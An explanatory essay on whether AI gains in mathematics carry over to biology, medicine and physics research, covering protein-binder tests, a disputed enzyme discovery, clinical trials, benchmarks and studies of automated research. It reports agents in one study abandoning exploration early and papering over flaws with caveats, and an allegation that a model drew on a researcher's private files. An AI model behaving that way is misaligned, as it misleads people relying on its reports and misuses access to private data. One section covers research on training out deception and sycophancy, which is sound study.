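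Published results can also be unreliable. When researchers repeated 50 experiments from well-known papers in cancer biology, the effects were typically 85 percent smaller than originally reported. Some of the repeats may have gone wrong too, because cells and reagents vary between laboratories. In mathematics, by contrast, experts can usually identify the step where a proof fails.

### Where laboratory checks work well

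Some experiments can check a prediction almost as reliably as an answer key. In the CASP competition, for example, researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. The researchers therefore cannot look up the answers, and a program can score each prediction as soon as the measurement is available. DeepMind's AlphaFold did so well in 2020 that many biologists considered the basic problem solved for single proteins. AlphaFold is a specialised network that learned from a large public collection of measured structures, so its success did not come from training on mathematics.

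Tests of whether two proteins bind are almost as clear. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. Many medicines work by binding to a target protein. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27 percent) bound, compared with 10 to 15 percent in a typical project. At least one design bound to each of 14 targets.

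Because so many of the designs bind, the test doesn't have to be perfect. Even if it wrongly passed 5 percent of the designs that don't bind, about 88 percent of those that passed would actually bind.

Adaptyv, which ran its part of the tests in an automated laboratory, concluded that the Claude models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. Adaptyv sells such tests, so it has a commercial interest in AI-designed proteins, but it and Anthropic released the sequences and measurements for others to examine.

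Claude's own contribution to the success is harder to judge. It chose the sites to target, ran existing specialised design programs and decided which results to keep, all without scientific guidance once it had started. But the starting prompt contained about 30,000 tokens of instructions on protein design, and biologists had already studied most of the targets extensively. None of the 90 designs for one target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to bind. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, an inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. General ability evidently doesn't fully predict success, even within protein design.

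Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for a chemical sample. In under 25 minutes, the model calculated that the sample was 96.4 percent pure, compared with 96.33 percent in the laboratory's own analysis. It first claimed that four peaks in the data had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked and found that only two had. Bubeck hopes mathematics will teach models this kind of self-correction, but one sample can't establish how often it happens, and there is no evidence that the model learned it from mathematics.

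Robots can make such checks faster. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which an OpenAI model designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks and revised them based on the results. Over several rounds, the laboratory tried about 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein without living cells, and the cost of production fell by 40 percent. The project had an easily measured goal and short rounds of experiments, both of which most questions about disease lack.

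### A discovery with a disputed history

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) claims a more open-ended success, in which Claude found the system with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and scientists have adapted it to edit genes.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues chose to study reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude agents then searched a collection of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. They found more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems (according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*), and examined about 20 closely. In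 a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences, each about 200 letters long, beside the gene for the enzyme and a second gene of unknown function.

The enzyme itself wasn't new. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the partner gene. The genome of one virus with the system had been public since 2021.

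Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that his team had identified the same sequences and their RNA in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work. The team had used Claude extensively, and he said the model had access to his thesis manuscript, the lab's shared folders and emails with collaborators.

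Mestre sees two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained Claude on his data, which he considers less likely, or its scientists may already have known about the sequences and steered the agents towards them. He admits he has no proof that Claude took the idea from his files.

Claude could also have found the repeats on its own. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the relevant DNA to seven of its models. The four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90 percent of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. When one model instead received the DNA in files, along with analysis tools, it noticed them in only 32 percent of attempts. In 39 percent of the attempts with files, it never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. So a model can spot this pattern by reading the DNA, without knowing Mestre's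 work. But the test started with the right piece of DNA, so it doesn't show who or what led the agents to that piece.

The same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats next to a different family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA. This makes an independent discovery by Claude more plausible, but also suggests that finding such patterns doesn't require anything like mathematical reasoning.

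If Mestre's account is right, his team has independently confirmed that the repeats exist, but Anthropic's claim to have discovered them is weaker. Their function is still unknown. Perfil reports that Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli*, which then produced small RNA molecules from them. The scientists haven't shown that the enzyme works or that it uses this RNA to make DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless told the UN Security Council that the system "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, though he called the finding preliminary. Mestre says the system doesn't resemble CRISPR at all.

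### Novices in a laboratory and patients in a clinic

A model that can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to help someone do it. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the leading language models of the time, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resembled a standard virology procedure.

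Few people completed the whole procedure: 4 in the group with AI (about 5 percent) and 5 in the group without it (about 7 percent). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but even that could be chance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. AI may therefore provide a useful benefit, but the trial rules out the idea that these models could turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks.

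That same summer, experimental models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The novices used different and probably weaker models, and models from late 2026 might help them much more. But a mathematician can copy a model's proof exactly, while a novice has to carry out a model's instructions by hand and may not notice when the cells look unhealthy.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a similar loss when members of the public used models for medical advice. They gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Users often left out important details or missed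 the right suggestion among several. The models were already old when the results came out, but the study shows that a model can do well on exams without leading to good outcomes for the people who use it.

Doctors are better able to use such advice. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that warned them of possible mistakes as they wrote their notes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and judged that clinicians with the tool had made 16 percent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 percent fewer in treatment than those without it. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so it would take a very large study to detect a modest improvement. Errors were easier to count, but the reviewing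 doctors had to judge what counted as one.

Some of the strongest evidence on patients comes from specialised image-reading software, not language models. In Sweden, more than 100,000 women took part in a randomised trial of breast screening with or without AI support. In the two years after screening, doctors found 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI support was no worse than ordinary screening. Recruitment began in 2021 and these results appeared in 2026. A language model released at the start of such a trial would be long out of date by the end, so we may never have good evidence about how the latest models affect patients' outcomes.

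### Progress in mathematics and in these sciences

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, rose quickly in 2026. Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent early in the year, and Fable 5 reached 88 percent months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Models have also improved greatly on science tests with answer keys. OpenAI reports that the score on GPQA rose from 39 to 92 percent in two years. Results on research tasks are less encouraging. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5 on the Research part of *FrontierScience*, though the two models appeared only four months apart. GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully completed only 20.6 percent of the scientific workflows in *Apodex 1.1*.

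The scores are higher where a program can mark the answer, which is roughly what Wei and Karpathy would predict. But the tests aren't equally hard or strict. A scientific workflow may require a dozen correct files, while a FrontierMath problem requires one correct answer. For a fair comparison, someone would have to give Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 the same biology tasks and see whether the improvement was similar to the one in mathematics.

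Outsiders can't easily test how good Fable 5 is at biology. In August 2026 Anthropic was still withholding protein design and other advanced biology from general users, because the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. A low biology score from the public version might therefore reflect the restrictions rather than the model's ability.

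## Choosing questions and judging research

In nearly all the tests described so far, a person chose the question for the model. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth pursuing and whether a finished study is any good. Suvrat Raju, who co-organised the physics test that GPT-6 Astra almost passed, told Kagan-Kans that physicists had "kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations". He added that people can keep asking models about open research, but "that's not an evaluation". Sky News Arabia reports that he thinks current models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth researching.

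Even in mathematics, checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Kit Yates imagines an AI proving that the square of any number divisible by two is divisible by four, then that the square of any number divisible by three is divisible by nine, and so on. Every theorem would be correct, but hardly any would be worth reading. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that mathematicians have similarly complained that OpenAI's October manuscripts contain no surprising ideas or new lines of inquiry. These mathematicians may be biased because they have careers to protect, and early judgments can be wrong. Mathematicians in the 16th century thought imaginary numbers were useless, but electrical engineers now depend on them.

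Anthropic has let Claude choose a problem, in a limited sense. The physicist Matt von Hippel had challenged AI companies to solve a big outstanding problem in his old field, the calculation of what happens when particles collide, and had suggested two. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve. Claude then completed an extremely long calculation in a simplified theory, using $1,000 to $2,000 of computing, and a specialist validated the result. Peter Woit writes in *Some HEP-TH News* that Claude apparently used known methods, and that he has no idea whether the result will help with the field's larger aims. Because Claude was asked what it could solve, the example doesn't show whether it can judge which problems are worth solving.

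### Research with a score

Models do well at research when every attempt gets a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, agreeing with users' mistakes and helping with harmful requests. Public benchmarks already measured all ten. Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and saw the score before proposing another.

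For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product, so a method that closes 60 percent of the gap on two and none on the third scores 0, although the ordinary average is 40. An agent therefore couldn't succeed with a trick that worked on only one benchmark.

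The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, so luck would inflate its score. If random variation typically moves a score by 2 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will appear about 5 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

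They also tested human guidance more fairly. In 30 runs the agents had to start from one of the researchers' ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so experienced researchers' sense of where to start added no measurable benefit, perhaps because each trial took only half an hour. An agent that can try 150 methods doesn't need to be good at guessing which to try first, but that guess matters much more in a field where each trial takes a year.

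People had already decided which faults to study and how to measure them. This mattered because when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model the agents used.

### Research that experts judged

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model two tasks without a score. Each task was to write a paper on the central question of an unpublished paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was prepared for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics processors. One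 of the original researchers then marked the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

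The agents' first ideas were also good, and both markers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they interpreted their results. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got some basic positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The tables agent used small tests to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, with about 110 hours still left. Viet Nguyen, who marked this paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

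Each agent could also send its drafts to another AI reviewer. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. Inc. Russia reports that documenting a problem instead of solving it was also one of the most common faults in the Carnegie Mellon test on open scientific problems. The AI reviewer may only appear to have good judgement, though, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

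The study was small, and its markers weren't neutral. They co-authored the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. But the verdicts weren't close, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes.

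Although both studies used Opus 4.8, the presence of a score may not fully explain their different results, because the agents also faced different competition. The agents in Chen's study had to beat ideas that people had developed in a day, while those in Kirgis's had to match papers that had taken months. Conference reviewers might have rejected the successful methods from Chen's study too. Of the methods for reducing agreement with users' mistakes, 98 percent used the same basic technique, which built on a published one.

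### Papers written in hours

A model can now write a physics paper much faster than people can judge it. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who had ChatGPT and Claude suggest ideas in high-energy physics, choose a topic and draft a paper together. The models finished within hours, and people then spent weeks checking the calculations.

*AI usage in string theory, a case study* (2026) may be the original account, although some details differ. Its author had ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 write papers section by section. Claude's resembled a master's thesis that a talented student had worked on for six months, and ChatGPT's was much better. After more exchanges, ChatGPT produced a solid draft, and the researchers began checking all its equations. The author suggests that physicists might now start with the paper and do the calculations afterwards.

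In *Vibe physics*, the physics professor Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes a similar experience. He guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation and produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The work took more than 110 drafts, and he found his own expertise essential for judging their accuracy.

If a model can write a paper in a day and a physicist needs three weeks to check it, the physicist can check about 17 a year, however many the model writes. Someone has to choose which papers to check, so the ability to recognise a promising one beforehand becomes more valuable as writing papers takes less time.

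### Ideas before and after testing

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write a research idea, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. They put all the ideas into a similar style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.6 for novelty and the experts' ideas averaged 4.8. But of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

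The next year, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the study. Each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts then reviewed. Ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, which now scored higher on several of these measures. The first reviewers had evidently been too impressed by ideas that sounded good, and a reward model trained on their ratings would have learned to make the same mistake.

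Chen's study provides a partial follow-up with a 2026 model. An AI judge rated the novelty of the winning methods for reducing two faults, agreeing with users' mistakes and seeking power. The agents' methods scored 39 and 42 out of 100, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41. When the researchers limited the agents to ideas the judge considered novel enough, the scores rose to 64 and 66. In simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better against power seeking but worse against agreement with mistakes, so novelty is still a poor guide to whether an idea will work.

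Other tests of research planning leave the choice of question to people. For example, the 2026 study *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* compares 24 proposals by models with eight by physicists, but the physicists supplied the title, background and goal for all 32.

### How often experts agree

A model can't match expert opinion closely if the experts disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how often reviewers disagree by giving the same papers to two committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

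These figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers, and both accept 12 of the same papers. Each then accepts 12 that the other rejects, so they disagree on 24 papers, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Committees that chose at random would disagree on about 36. The reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict, but acceptance still depended a lot on who read the paper.

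Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper got. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

Reviewers in medicine may do no better. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications for cancer research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. All the applications were fairly strong, which makes agreement harder.

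When experts' verdicts serve as the answer key, their disagreement limits a model's score, but the model can still agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two experts each pick the better of two ideas 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always picked the better idea would agree with each of them 80 percent of the time.

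In Si's 2024 study, two halves of the reviewers agreed only 56 percent of the time about whether an idea was among the best or the worst. The best AI judge in the study scored 53 percent, close to guessing. Newer models may do better, but if the same assumptions hold, even a perfect judge would agree with either half of the reviewers only about 67 percent of the time.

### Measuring taste

Researchers can test taste by asking a person or a model to predict which of two methods will work better, which paper will be cited more or which finding will replicate. A program can check these predictions once the outcomes are known, so the test doesn't rely on opinions and could also provide training rewards.

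In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the first kind of prediction. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from AI papers to predict which idea in each pair had performed better on benchmarks, and let it search for earlier papers. It picked the better idea in 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. On pairs about language processing, it was right 64 percent of the time, while 25 human experts were right 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. It was also right about 64 percent of the time on unpublished ideas.

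OpenAI's o3 was much better at mathematics than GPT-4.1, but it did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. Skill in mathematics apparently didn't give o3 this kind of taste, whereas training on past results gave it to a model that was weaker at mathematics. This is evidence against transfer from mathematics, but it supports using training on checkable outcomes in other fields. However, this is only one task, and o3 is far behind the models of late 2026.

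Even modest accuracy would considerably help a laboratory that could test only one of eight ideas. If a judge compares the ideas in a knockout tournament and picks the better idea in 64 percent of comparisons, the best idea wins about 26 percent of the time, twice as often as it would by chance.

Researchers in the social and behavioural sciences have bet on whether findings would replicate, and these prediction markets were right for 73 percent of 103 findings. In 2020 Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi trained a model on the text of studies that others had tried to replicate, and it was right 65 to 78 percent of the time on new sets of studies. To predict long-term influence, James Weis and Joseph Jacobson built a program that they reported in 2021 had identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies from past publication records. It used patterns in the network of papers and authors, so it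 may have detected growing attention without assessing the ideas themselves.

These results support the view that models can learn taste from the history of research. At a discussion reported by Physics World, four experts broadly agreed that people's contribution to physics now lies in taste, creativity or asking good questions. But two of them, who disagreed about how much AI threatens physicists, both predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

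However, none of these predictions measures whether a question is worth asking. A study showing that tall parents tend to have tall children would almost certainly replicate, but it would teach us nothing new. Citations partly reflect fashion. Past records also contain no outcomes for good questions that nobody pursued.

What counts as a good question also depends on what people want. Scientists from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences write in *Come l'IA sta rimodellando la scoperta in matematica e fisica* (Contropiano, 2026) that questions come partly from practical problems and partly from a field's own aesthetic standards. Von Hippel's blog post *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (4gravitons, 2026) argues that the best research isn't obvious. He writes that a machine asked for the most useful model of the universe for some near-term goal probably wouldn't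 consider theoretical high-energy physics. A particle theorist might call that bad taste, even though the machine would have answered the question correctly.
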